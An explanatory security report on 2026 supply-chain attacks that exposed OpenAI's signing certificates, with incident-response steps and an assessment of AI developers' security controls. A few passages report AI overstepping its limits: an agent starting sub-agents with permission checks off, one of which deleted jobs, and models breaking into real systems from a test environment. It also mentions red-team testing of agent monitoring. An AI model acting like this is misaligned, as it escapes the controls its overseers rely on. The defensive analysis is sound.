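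On 31 March, the automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran version 1.14.1 of Axios. Attackers had deceived the library's maintainer over Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Techzine's *OpenAI replaces certificates following Axios incident* (2026). The signing job had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and both versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and to the material used to notarise those apps.

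OpenAI blamed two faults in the job's configuration. The job referred to an action by a floating tag instead of a commit hash, and it had no minimum release age, so it accepted a version only hours old.

Treating the certificate as stolen was the safer decision, even though OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied it. OpenAI based that conclusion on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate and the order of the job's steps. If the malware finished before the certificate arrived, it had nothing to copy. However, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) describes the malware as a remote-access program, which gives an attacker continuing control of a machine. If it was still running when the certificate arrived, it could have copied the certificate. OpenAI also cites "other mitigating factors" without naming them,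 so outsiders can't judge how firmly it ruled out theft.

The company hired an outside forensics firm, rebuilt its Mac apps with a new certificate and worked with Apple to stop further notarisation under the old one. It reviewed every notarisation under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. It also checked its published apps for unauthorised changes. It told the public on 10 April and set the old certificate's revocation for 8 May.

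### May 2026: two employee devices

The TanStack attack began on 11 May, and two days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had reached two employees' devices. The attackers copied some credentials from internal repositories that held signing certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows. OpenAI also lists Android among the affected signing keys, but it doesn't state whether the attackers copied any of the keys.

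After the Axios incident, OpenAI began introducing, in stages, software that checks where packages come from and a minimum release age for new packages. The two devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

Companies introduce such settings in stages because a mistake could stop every engineer's builds at once. But engineers who can open repositories containing signing keys should be among the first to get the protection. Moving the keys from the repositories into hardware security modules (HSMs) would have been better still. It wouldn't have required changing anyone's laptop, and it would have given OpenAI much less reason to replace certificates on several platforms.

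The Mac certificate that OpenAI withdrew in June was the replacement it had introduced after the Axios incident, so Mac users faced two update deadlines five weeks apart. OpenAI had used that replacement to sign versions 0.119.0 through 0.130.0 of the Codex command-line tool.

| | Axios incident | TanStack incident |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 31 March | 11 May at the earliest |
| What the malware reached | The Mac signing job | Two employee devices and some internal repositories |
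| Public notice | 10 April, 10 days after exposure | 13 May, 2 days after the attack began |
| Evidence of theft | OpenAI thinks the certificate was probably not copied | Thieves copied some credentials from repositories that held signing certificates |
| Platforms affected | macOS | macOS, Windows, iOS and Android |
| Mac revocation date | 8 May, 38 days after exposure | 12 June, 32 days after the attack began |

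### Blocking notarisation at once and revoking later

In both cases, OpenAI said it delayed revoking the certificate because revocation would also have stopped its genuine apps. Once Apple refuses to notarise anything new under the old certificate, macOS blocks a fake app signed with the stolen key by default, while the genuine apps keep working. OpenAI therefore gave users about a month to update and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

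This plan is reasonable for most Mac users if nobody notarised malware before the block. OpenAI's review of the notarisation records is good evidence on that point.

The delay exposes people who bypass the warning and open the app anyway. It could also expose businesses that approve apps by OpenAI's Team ID alone. The thief's malware would carry the same Team ID, so a business's allowlist might let it run if it arrived by a route that avoids Apple's check on downloads.

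In August 2026, criminals used Google Sites pages and stolen advertising accounts to promote a fake Codex download, according to TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex*. The pages got Mac users to open Terminal, the program for typing instructions to the system, and paste in commands that led to an infostealer. So some users will follow instructions that defeat the Mac's protections. But the criminals apparently did not need OpenAI's signature, and revoking a certificate would not have stopped them. A stolen key probably adds little to the danger these users face, which favours delaying revocation.

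The right length for the delay depends on how quickly people update. Suppose an app has one million Mac users, and each day a tenth of the remaining old copies are updated. After d days, 1,000,000 × 0.9^d old copies are left:

| Days before revocation | Old copies that stop working |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 7 | 478,000 |
| 14 | 229,000 |
| 28 | 52,000 |

Waiting two weeks to revoke the certificate spares about 771,000 people a broken app, and waiting two more spares only another 177,000. If the danger from a fake app is the same every day, the later weeks are harder to justify. Actual updates won't slow this smoothly, because some people open the app once a month. A developer can count how many old copies still contact its servers and revoke the certificate when that number stops falling.

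This plan depends on notarisation, so it doesn't help with a stolen Windows signing key, which a thief can use until the issuer revokes the certificate. OpenAI's May notice sets a revocation date for the Mac certificate but none for the Windows one.

### What users saw after the revocation

OpenAI had warned that revocation might block new downloads and first-time launches. Apple's *Developer ID* says that revocation also prevents installed copies from launching. The events in May matched Apple's description. Macs with old copies of ChatGPT, Codex or Atlas displayed a warning that the app contained malware and moved it to the Trash, sometimes straight after a restart, according to heise online's *Alleged malware*. heise's editors saw this happen with Atlas. Up-to-date copies kept working.

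The Mac warning about OpenAI's apps looked the same as one for real malware, as Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Apps auf dem Mac* points out. OpenAI had announced the deadline in its apps, according to AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware* (2026), but people who rarely opened them could easily have missed it. Users had to download the apps again.

Matiello11 (2026), in *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, reported that macOS deleted the app and then also deleted a new installer downloaded from OpenAI's website. This is only one forum post, and the user may have opened an old file by mistake. Still, a developer should test every download link on a clean Mac before the revocation date, including links to the small installers that fetch the main app.

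A false malware warning also leads people to look for a new copy of the app, and some will find a fake one in a search advertisement. The developer can reduce this risk by delivering the update through the app and telling users weeks ahead what the warning will look like.

### What timestamps change

On both Windows and macOS, trusted timestamps keep software working after its certificate expires, but when a certificate is revoked, their effect depends on the system.

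On Windows, a certificate's issuer can backdate a revocation. Signatures timestamped before the revocation date stay valid, while later ones and those without a timestamp fail. A thief can't backdate a signature, because the timestamp comes from a service the thief doesn't control. After its 2012 break-in, Adobe revoked its certificate in October only for code signed after 10 July.

Revoking a Developer ID certificate affects every Mac app signed with it, regardless of the date on the app's timestamp. *Mac Code Signing at 20* (2026), on Michael Tsai's blog, explains that macOS accepts an old signature if the certificate was valid at the time of signing and has not been revoked since.

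In the next table, a company believes 31 March is the earliest date a thief could have copied its key. The issuer of its Windows certificate dates the revocation to that day, and Apple revokes its Mac certificate on 8 May. All the files have timestamps.

| File signed with the old key | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine app, signed 1 March | Still valid | Blocked |
| Genuine app, signed 5 April | Fails | Blocked |
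| Malware, signed 2 April | Fails | Blocked |
| Malware, signed 25 March after an earlier theft that nobody noticed | Still valid | Blocked |

The last row describes the danger of choosing a date in the past. The company should pick the earliest day the theft could have happened, not the day it found the malware, and re-sign any genuine apps that the earlier date disables. Even then, Windows doesn't normally check an ordinary program's signature each time it starts, so malware already installed may keep running.

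Apps from official stores are easier to deal with. According to Apple's *Certificates*, revoking a developer's App Store certificate doesn't affect apps already in the store, though the developer needs a new certificate for the next upload. OpenAI told its iOS and Windows users that they didn't need to do anything, and applech2's *OpenAI、2026年3月のAxiosに続きTanStack npmサプライチェーン攻撃の影響を受けたとして再び署名証明書を更新* (2026) explains that both apps update through their stores. But revoking the certificate for a company's in-house iPhone apps stops them from running until the company distributes new versions.

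Apple's documentation is inconsistent about Mac installer packages whose certificate has expired but not been revoked. According to one page, the package needs a new signature. According to another, the old signature is still valid if it has a trusted timestamp. Michael Tsai's blog indicates that the second page is current and that Apple changed the rule several years before updating its guidance. Under both versions of the rule, revoking the installer certificate blocks the package.

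### The order of work

In May, OpenAI isolated the affected machines and accounts, ended sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted code deployment, and examined user behavior and credential use. The steps below follow a similar order, with reasons for each. Different people can work on some steps at the same time, but nobody should issue new secrets while the thief can still read them.

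1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it from every network, and keep it for investigators instead of wiping it. Blocking the malware's known address isn't enough. Hunt.io told The Hacker News that malware from the TanStack campaign had three ways to send out stolen data. If its main server was unreachable, it searched public GitHub messages for a new address, and if that failed it used the victim's own GitHub account.
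2. **End the sessions.** Start with the identity provider, so that the thief can't open new applications, then end the sessions in each application separately.
3. **Revoke the tokens.** Begin with any that can create credentials, read a secret store or change a build job. Remove tokens, login keys and accounts that the thief may have added. Pause releases and deployments while this goes on.
4. **Stop new signatures.** Ask Apple to block notarisation under the affected certificate, and withdraw every account's permission to sign with a key held in an HSM.
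5. **Replace the secrets from a clean machine.** A new password typed on an infected laptop goes straight to the thief. Generate new signing keys as well as new certificates.
6. **Review the records.** Compare signatures, notarisations and published packages with the company's own list of releases. Go back to the earliest possible date of the theft.
7. **Release again.** Rebuild the software on machines that the malware never reached, sign it with the new key and get users to update.
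8. **Revoke the old certificate.** Do this at once if anyone finds malware signed with it, or if the platform has no equivalent of Apple's notarisation block.
9. **Watch for misuse.** Keep alerts on the old credentials for months, since the thief may have sold them to someone who hasn't tried them yet.

Apple's product security team accepts emailed requests to revoke compromised Developer ID certificates. It makes sense to draft that email in advance and record who can approve sending it.

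Business customers need notice too. After its certificate changed, OpenAI published the new fingerprint for companies that use application allowlists. A company that checks the fingerprint will block the app signed with the new certificate until someone updates the list, so the developer should publish the new fingerprint before releasing the new version. The fingerprint is also a better test of whether a copy is out of date than the version number, because sources disagree on the last ChatGPT Desktop release under the old certificate. OpenAI's May notice gives 1.2026.118, while applech2 lists 1.2026.125.

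### Why a new password is not enough

Most people's first reaction to a break-in is to change their password, but a stolen token may keep working afterwards. Whether the change also cancels the token depends on the service:

| What the thief has | Does a password change stop it? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| A browser session on the same site | Often, but some sites leave other sessions open | Ending all sessions |
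| A session in an application reached through single sign-on | Usually not until that session ends | Ending it in the application |
| A refresh token held by an app | It depends on the service | Withdrawing the app's access |
| An API key or publishing token | Usually not | Deleting the token |
| An SSH key | No | Removing the public key from every account and server |
| A stateless access token | Often not | Waiting for it to expire, or blocking it on each service that accepts it |

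The surest way to find out which credentials still work after a password change is to test them before an incident. A tester creates one credential of each type on a spare account, changes the password, and tries them all from another machine. Any that still work belong on the company's incident checklist.

The security team, rather than the employee, should end the sessions and delete the tokens, because employees may reasonably object that they have already done what the login page asked. Employees also can't see most of their sessions and tokens, and may not remember a token they created two years ago.

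### Trivy: an incomplete rotation

A company can follow all these steps and still miss one credential. In March 2026, this happened to the makers of Trivy, a free security scanner that many build jobs run.

*Trivy supply chain attack* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind the Trivy scanner, reports that attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's automated jobs in late February and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the replacement was incomplete, and the attackers kept access through credentials that still worked. On 19 March, they published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.

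The attackers also altered two actions that other projects use to run Trivy. They pointed 76 of the 77 version tags in one action to credential-stealing malware and replaced all seven tags in the other, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026). Projects that referred to the actions by tag would then have run the malware inside their own build jobs, alongside their secrets. Hunt.io linked the attack to servers used by TeamPCP, the group behind the later TanStack campaign.

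Mondoo attributes the failure to the team revoking its credentials over a few days rather than all at once. During that time, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets, though Mondoo does not say that this is how they kept their access. UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) also blames this gap in the rotation for the second attack.

The new secrets can leak. For example, a thief might have a GitHub token that can change build jobs and a copy of the project's npm token.

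- At 09:00, the team creates a new npm token, saves it in the build service and deletes the old one.
- At 11:00, the thief uses the GitHub token to start a job that reads the new npm token and sends it out.
- At 15:00, the team revokes the GitHub token and declares the work finished.

The team has replaced both tokens, but the thief can still publish on npm. If the team had revoked the GitHub token at 09:00 and then created the new npm token, the thief would have had no working token. Revoking credentials in this order interrupts releases for a few hours, but a second attack would do much more harm.

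Grafana Labs detected the TanStack malware on 11 May, the day the attack began, and quickly replaced a large number of GitHub tokens. It believed it had replaced every credential involved, but it missed a token because it had wrongly judged one automated workflow to be unaffected. The attackers used that token to get into its repositories, and on 16 May Grafana Labs received a demand for money to keep its source code private. It decided not to pay.

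Cloudflare made a similar mistake in 2023. After thieves stole credentials through a breach at Okta, its login supplier, Cloudflare replaced many of them but left out one access token and three service accounts that it wrongly believed were unused. In November, attackers used them to reach its internal wiki and source code.

Grafana and Cloudflare decided which credentials to replace by judging which ones were affected or in use. A safer rule is to replace every credential that the infected machine or job could have read. OpenAI did something close to this in May when it replaced all credentials across the affected repositories. Following this rule takes longer, and much of the work will turn out to have been unnecessary, but nobody has to judge each credential correctly. Someone should then try every old credential and confirm that it fails.

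### Noticing a theft

The response can't start until somebody notices the theft, and decoy credentials are one of the cheapest ways to detect it. A decoy is a working key that gives access to nothing of value and that no legitimate user or program has any reason to use. The owner leaves it where malware searches, such as in a cloud settings file, and sets an alarm that goes off when anyone tries it.

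Decoy keys would help detect thefts like those of the AI keys that Wiz traced in late 2026. If the thieves had tested a decoy alongside the real keys, it would have alerted the owner within the first half hour, days before the heavy use began. If each laptop and build job has its own decoy, the alert also shows the owner which machine to isolate.

A thief who tries only some of the stolen credentials may miss the decoys. If a laptop holds r real credentials and d decoys, and the thief picks k of them at random, the chance of trying at least one decoy is

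1 − C(r, k) / C(r + d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 18 real credentials, 2 decoys and 5 tries, the chance is about 45%. With 5 decoys it is about 75%. Automated tools that test everything would set off the alarm every time.

Careful thieves try to recognise decoys. An AWS key, for example, reveals which account it belongs to, so thieves can easily avoid one from an account known to supply decoys. A decoy also works only if the thief has to present it to a service to use it. A thief can sign malware with a decoy signing key on a private computer without alerting anyone, so it is better to put a decoy API key in the same folder.

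Use of a token from a new device or network is another warning sign, though a more reliable one for programs than for people. A build token should be used only from the build service, so a request from a home internet connection is a strong reason to revoke it. But people change phones and travel. If 500 employees each cause two such alerts a month, the security team gets 12,000 a year, of which perhaps one or two are thefts. Asking employees to touch a hardware security key whenever they use a new device resolves most of these alerts automatically. Malware that works through the employee's own browser won't cause an alert.

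The third place to look is the company's own logs. If they show a new token that nobody remembers creating, a package version with no matching release or a notarisation outside working hours, responders should immediately ask the person named in the entry about it. Like the signing service's log, these logs should be stored where ordinary administrators can't edit them.

If a thief copies a key and signs files with it on another machine, no log will record those signatures. Apple's records cover only files submitted for notarisation, so OpenAI's clean review rules out notarised malware signed with its certificate, but not theft of the key. Windows has no equivalent record. The owner can search public malware collections for files signed with its certificate, but this works only if someone has already found and uploaded one.

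## What AI developers disclose about their controls, and how to check them

Outsiders assessing how well an AI developer protects its keys and tokens usually have to start with what the company publishes. Anthropic's disclosures since May 2025 are detailed enough to analyse, but most concern model weights, so readers have to work out what they imply for staff sessions and signing keys.

### Anthropic's account of May 2025

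Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the stronger of two sets of protections Anthropic was using at the time. Both sets come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for how much protection a model needs.

An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who copies one employee's token therefore can't reach the weights without also deceiving or compromising the second person. But malware on the employee's laptop could wait until a colleague approves a genuine request, then use the access until it expires.

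Anthropic also named several controls on laptops, code and networks:

- Employees' devices run only approved programs. Anthropic claims that this and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware", which is a modest claim.
- Repositories that hold model weights or security infrastructure accept only signed commits. Some changes need extra reviews, and Claude helps to review routine ones.
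- The build pipeline verifies signatures, using the SLSA framework for provenance.
- Network limits slow the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights.

The last control works because weights are large. Sending S bytes at r bits per second takes 8S/r seconds, so 2 terabytes would take 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, 44 hours at 100 megabits per second and more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. A 2-kilobyte signing key would take less than two milliseconds even at the slowest rate. Limits on outbound data can therefore protect weights but give keys and tokens almost no protection. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and didn't publish the rate.

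ASL-3 covers criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by states. Anthropic places three kinds of attacker out of scope:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or by recruiting an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws
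- "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have standing access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access

The third exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal the weights. The two-party rule still applies to them, but Anthropic doesn't claim the rule would stop them.

Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work, so some people or systems were evidently exempt in May 2025. The public account doesn't identify them.

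### The ten controls of 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls on weight security. Several of them bear directly on stolen tokens:

| Control | Against a token copied to the thief's machine | Against malware working from the employee's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | The copy lasts at most an hour, if the old token stops working at the new login | The malware can use the new session too |
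| Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks | The request fails | The request comes from an approved network and passes |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights | The thief can't start a new login, but a token copied after login may still work | The device is already approved |
| A second employee must approve access to weights | The thief needs another person's help | The malware can use an approval that the employee obtained |
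| Only approved programs can run | No effect once the thief has the token | The malware may never start |

Of the controls in the table, the one in the second row protects most directly against a copied token, and Anthropic gives this as its purpose. It covers "sensitive resources", and the hourly login covers privileged cloud accounts. Neither description mentions sessions at the code host or a package registry, though thieves used such sessions in several of the 2026 attacks.

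The other five controls are hardware security keys, limits on outbound data, restrictions on where staff can store weights, separation of networks and central monitoring. None of the ten controls covers release-signing keys. The signed commits and build checks of May 2025 come closest, but they don't show where Anthropic keeps the keys for its apps or who can use them.

The August Risk Report lists the same ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls, but redacted the caveats and didn't say which six. It's reasonable to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions leave readers with evidence that the controls exist and little evidence of how much they cover.

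Anthropic also states in the August report that no leading AI developer, including itself, can yet stop a nation-state that uses new chains of unknown flaws. It expects the problem to grow, partly because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies.

An incident in the same report shows how much monitoring coverage matters. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still misses some staff and some use of sensitive clusters.

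Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. These are the right kinds of change, though the post doesn't give the number of accounts before or after the cut.

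The effort overlooked model evaluations, especially those run by external companies. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems from a misconfigured external test environment. Anthropic now asks testers who work with less-restricted models to keep API keys outside the test environment. This practice would have made it harder for GTG-50020 to take an AI vendor's keys from its evaluation sandbox.

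In its roadmap update of 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security to find out how much isolation would slow its staff. The prototype did not have matching physical security controls. The company has listed the controls it would need and started to put them into production, and it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

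Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The list now includes the physical security of its data centres. The company also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI searching them for signs of theft or sabotage. An assessor can hold the company to these dates, but it could complete "a strong majority" of the list without making the one improvement that would stop a theft.

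### The contractors' API key

The August report also describes a credential theft by a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers, whose staff rate and correct model answers. The contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was among Anthropic's most capable models at the time.

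The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the durations from the report:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| The access path was open | Several weeks |
| Mythos Preview was reachable through it | About two weeks |
| From Anthropic learning of the access to containing it | Within 90 minutes |
| From Anthropic learning of the access to closing the path | The same day |

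Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026. Its ninety-minute response was fast, but Mythos Preview had already been exposed for more than 200 times as long. A developer that reports only its containment time omits the period when its own monitoring failed to detect the incident.

The contractors had access to a powerful model without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. A setting meant only for internal use had kept those filters off for all traffic on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms for eleven months. The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not enter Anthropic's core networks.

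The same setting had also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught, so the log would have looked clean to anyone who checked it. Anthropic's later review found no clear misuse, but the company now thinks it more likely that similar faults exist elsewhere. An assessor should therefore trigger an alarm on purpose and confirm that it reaches the log, because an empty log may only mean that logging was off.

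### Does Anthropic meet its own commitments?

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a determined team inside one of Anthropic's cloud hosts could probably take its model weights, which would put Anthropic in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams. But a model's weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them, and Anthropic's hosts are large technology companies, some with competing AI models.

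Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that a policy update of 14 May 2025 had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. The critic then questioned how many people that exclusion covers. If it includes everyone at a cloud company who can get access to machines that process weights, it might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. The critic and others who had read the policy had expected 50 to 100.

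Another Anthropic employee read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering people with authorised access to the weights. On that reading, data-centre staff without such authorisation remain in scope. The employee believed Anthropic was highly protected against those staff, but added that they didn't know all the details and that the judgement was for others to make. The critic doubted the claim.

One reply described Nitro, the system beneath Amazon's rented servers, which gives Amazon's own operators no way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have often defeated such protections.

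The critic has shown that the commitment was unclear, since two staff members interpreted it differently in their answers. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic broke it, because neither side produced a test. The NCC review is good evidence about operators' logins at one cloud provider, but weaker evidence about someone who can open the machine. It doesn't cover other providers.

Anthropic's February 2026 report again defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". The company has also dropped the fixed lists of required controls in earlier versions of its policy because it found the lists too rigid. It is now freer to adopt better controls, but outsiders have fewer specific promises to check.

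### RAND's five security levels

Claims about weight security are easier to compare when they name an attacker. RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale for this in its 2024 report on securing model weights. Each of the five security levels (SL) describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
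| SL1 | An amateur | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | A few weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency on one of its highest priorities | A thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion |

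RAND warned that adequate protection would require much more investment than developers were on course to make. It considered SL5 not yet achievable and said that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

The report treats stolen credentials as one of several kinds of attack. It mainly recommends that developers keep copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and harden the software through which staff and programs use the weights. These measures would also limit what an attacker could do with a stolen credential.

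In the thefts of 2026, criminals with far less money than a state copied session and publishing tokens. This suggests a stricter test for credentials. If a cookie copied from an engineer's laptop gives access to the systems that hold weights, the developer can't credibly claim SL3, even if all its staff have hardware keys. AI-driven tools such as ARTEX may also let a small group do work that once took ten people.

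Google DeepMind has used the SL scale most directly. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could seriously help with certain weapons or cyberattacks, rising to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Recommending SL4 doesn't mean Google claims to have reached it. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers roughly the same outside attackers as SL3 but leaves out some of the insiders that SL3 includes.

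### OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral

OpenAI described controls on its research systems in a 2024 post on secure infrastructure. Access to sensitive resources, including weights, can require approval from more than one person and expires after a set time. OpenAI also restricts who can start certain infrastructure jobs, and several people must approve a change before it enters the code that those jobs deploy.

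The controls OpenAI described in its post resemble Anthropic's. They didn't prevent the two incidents that led OpenAI to replace its signing certificates in 2026. OpenAI hadn't broken a promise, because the post was about research systems, but a customer who relied on it as a description of the whole company would have been misled.

Google has described Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks software before it runs on the company's own servers. It can require that a second person reviewed the code and that a trusted build system produced the program. This is close to the release approval an assessor would look for, but it concerns software on Google's servers, so the assessor would need to ask separately about how apps for customers are signed.

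Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sets rules for models that cross its risk thresholds. For the most dangerous models, it limits access to a small number of experts and commits Meta to preventing theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition is hard to test because only Meta can judge what is practicable for its business.

xAI's 2025 risk framework claims security good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. A more useful disclosure came after an embarrassment. In May 2025, someone changed the instructions given to xAI's chatbot Grok without authorisation, and the company admitted that the change had bypassed its code review. It promised new checks so that employees could not alter those instructions without a review. An assessor could ask for a demonstration, since a review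 that one employee can bypass gives little protection against a thief with that employee's token.

The best public evidence about Mistral's release controls comes from its May 2026 incident. Because the malicious upload bypassed trusted publishing, an assessor should ask which other publishing routes were open and whether Mistral has closed them.

None of these statements gives the length of a staff session or lists the identities that can trigger a release signature. A company may have good reasons not to publish these details, but it has much less reason to withhold them from an assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement.

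### What the EU code and California's SB 53 require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show that they comply by following the July 2025 Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

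Under the code, developers should state which attackers they intend to stop. They should allow only authorised people and programs to access unreleased model weights, enforce this with multi-factor login, and audit that access at least every six months. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, usually within five days of learning of it.

Most of this information goes to the Commission's AI Office. The public may get a summary, but only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce serious risks. Under the Act, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models start on 2 August 2026. It can then request documents and fine a developer that gives misleading answers. These answers are normally confidential, so an assessor would have to ask the developer for a copy.

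California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised change or transfer. A developer may redact details for security reasons but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether the developer follows its framework, so an assessor has reason to quote the framework back to the company.

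SB 53's reporting rule on theft counts stolen or altered weights as a critical safety incident only if they lead to death or injury. A stolen signing key or session token would often fall outside this rule, so a developer can comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about either.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers the protection of weights. The company handles SB 53's requirements separately from its Risk Reports, so an assessor needs to read both sets of documents and note any differences in scope.

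### From a published claim to evidence

Developers often cite security certificates and audit reports when asked how they protect credentials. Anthropic, for example, has an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that the company has a system for managing security risks. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is more specific: an auditor tests whether chosen controls worked over a period of months. Either can leave out the signing system, so the assessor should read the scope first.

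Outside testing is stronger evidence if the tester could choose what to attack. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is good evidence about the monitoring, but it doesn't show whether a stolen token would work.

Nobody has yet done the same for the Risk Reports as a whole. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can request an outside review of the reports but had not done so for the August one. Anthropic had one of its own models check the draft against internal records, and the model flagged one section as more reassuring than those records supported. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that criticism, but a developer's own model is not an independent reviewer.

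An assessor also has to decide how many jobs to sample. Suppose a company has 200 build jobs and 10 of them contain a stored publishing token. Checking 20 jobs at random gives about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10, and checking 60 gives about a 97% chance. A better method is to have the build service list every stored secret, then use the sample to check that the list is complete.

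The list of identities that can sign a release needs the same care. In a made-up company, two release managers approve every signature, and the company tells the assessor that two people can sign. The permission records show a longer list:

| Who or what | How it could get a signature | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Release managers | Approve the request | 2 |
| The signing job | Sends files to the signing service | 1 |
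| Engineers who can edit the job's workflow file | Change which file the job sends | 14 |
| Cloud administrators | Give themselves permission to use the key | 4 |
| An outside supplier's app with write access to the repository | Change the workflow file | 1 |

The true number is 22. If the signing service refuses any file that lacks a manager's approval, the engineers and the app can't get a signature without one, but the four administrators still can. The assessor should ask the company to try each route with a harmless file.

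### Ten questions for an assessor

The company should agree to these tests in writing and run them on test accounts and test files. The session test in the first row needs one attempt from a machine outside the company's network and another from a second machine inside it, because a network rule like Anthropic's could block the first attempt and allow the second.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Answer that should worry the assessor |
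|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a copied session work on another machine? | A live replay of copied cookies and command-line credentials, at the identity provider, code host and cloud console | "All our staff use hardware keys" |
| 2. Which identities can trigger a release signature? | Permission records from the key store, build service and repository, including everyone who can change those permissions | A list of job titles, or only the names of the official approvers |
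| 3. Can anyone copy a signing key? | A key attestation for each platform's key, plus proof that any backup has the same protection | "It's encrypted in our secret store" |
| 4. Can one person publish a release alone? | A failed attempt to do so by an engineer, then by an administrator | The rule exists in a policy document, but the system doesn't enforce it |
| 5. What could an infected library reach during a release? | A harmless test library that reports which credentials it can read in each job | "Our tokens last only 15 minutes" |
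| 6. Which long-lived tokens still work? | Full lists from the code host, package registries, cloud accounts and model hubs, with owners and dates of last use | No central list, or tokens whose owners have left |
| 7. Who and what is exempt from the controls? | A register of exempt staff, machines and suppliers, with a reason and an end date for each | "Nobody", from a company that keeps no register |
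| 8. Do servers refuse altered weights and filter settings? | A test copy with one changed byte, another with a changed filter threshold and a third with no signature, each followed by a restart | The server records a warning and starts anyway |
| 9. How long would a stolen credential go unnoticed? | An unannounced use of a decoy key, timed from first use to alert and from alert to revocation | Only the time from discovery to containment |
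| 10. Who outside the company has tested all this? | The full report, with its scope, the findings still open and a retest of the fixes | A certificate or a one-page summary |
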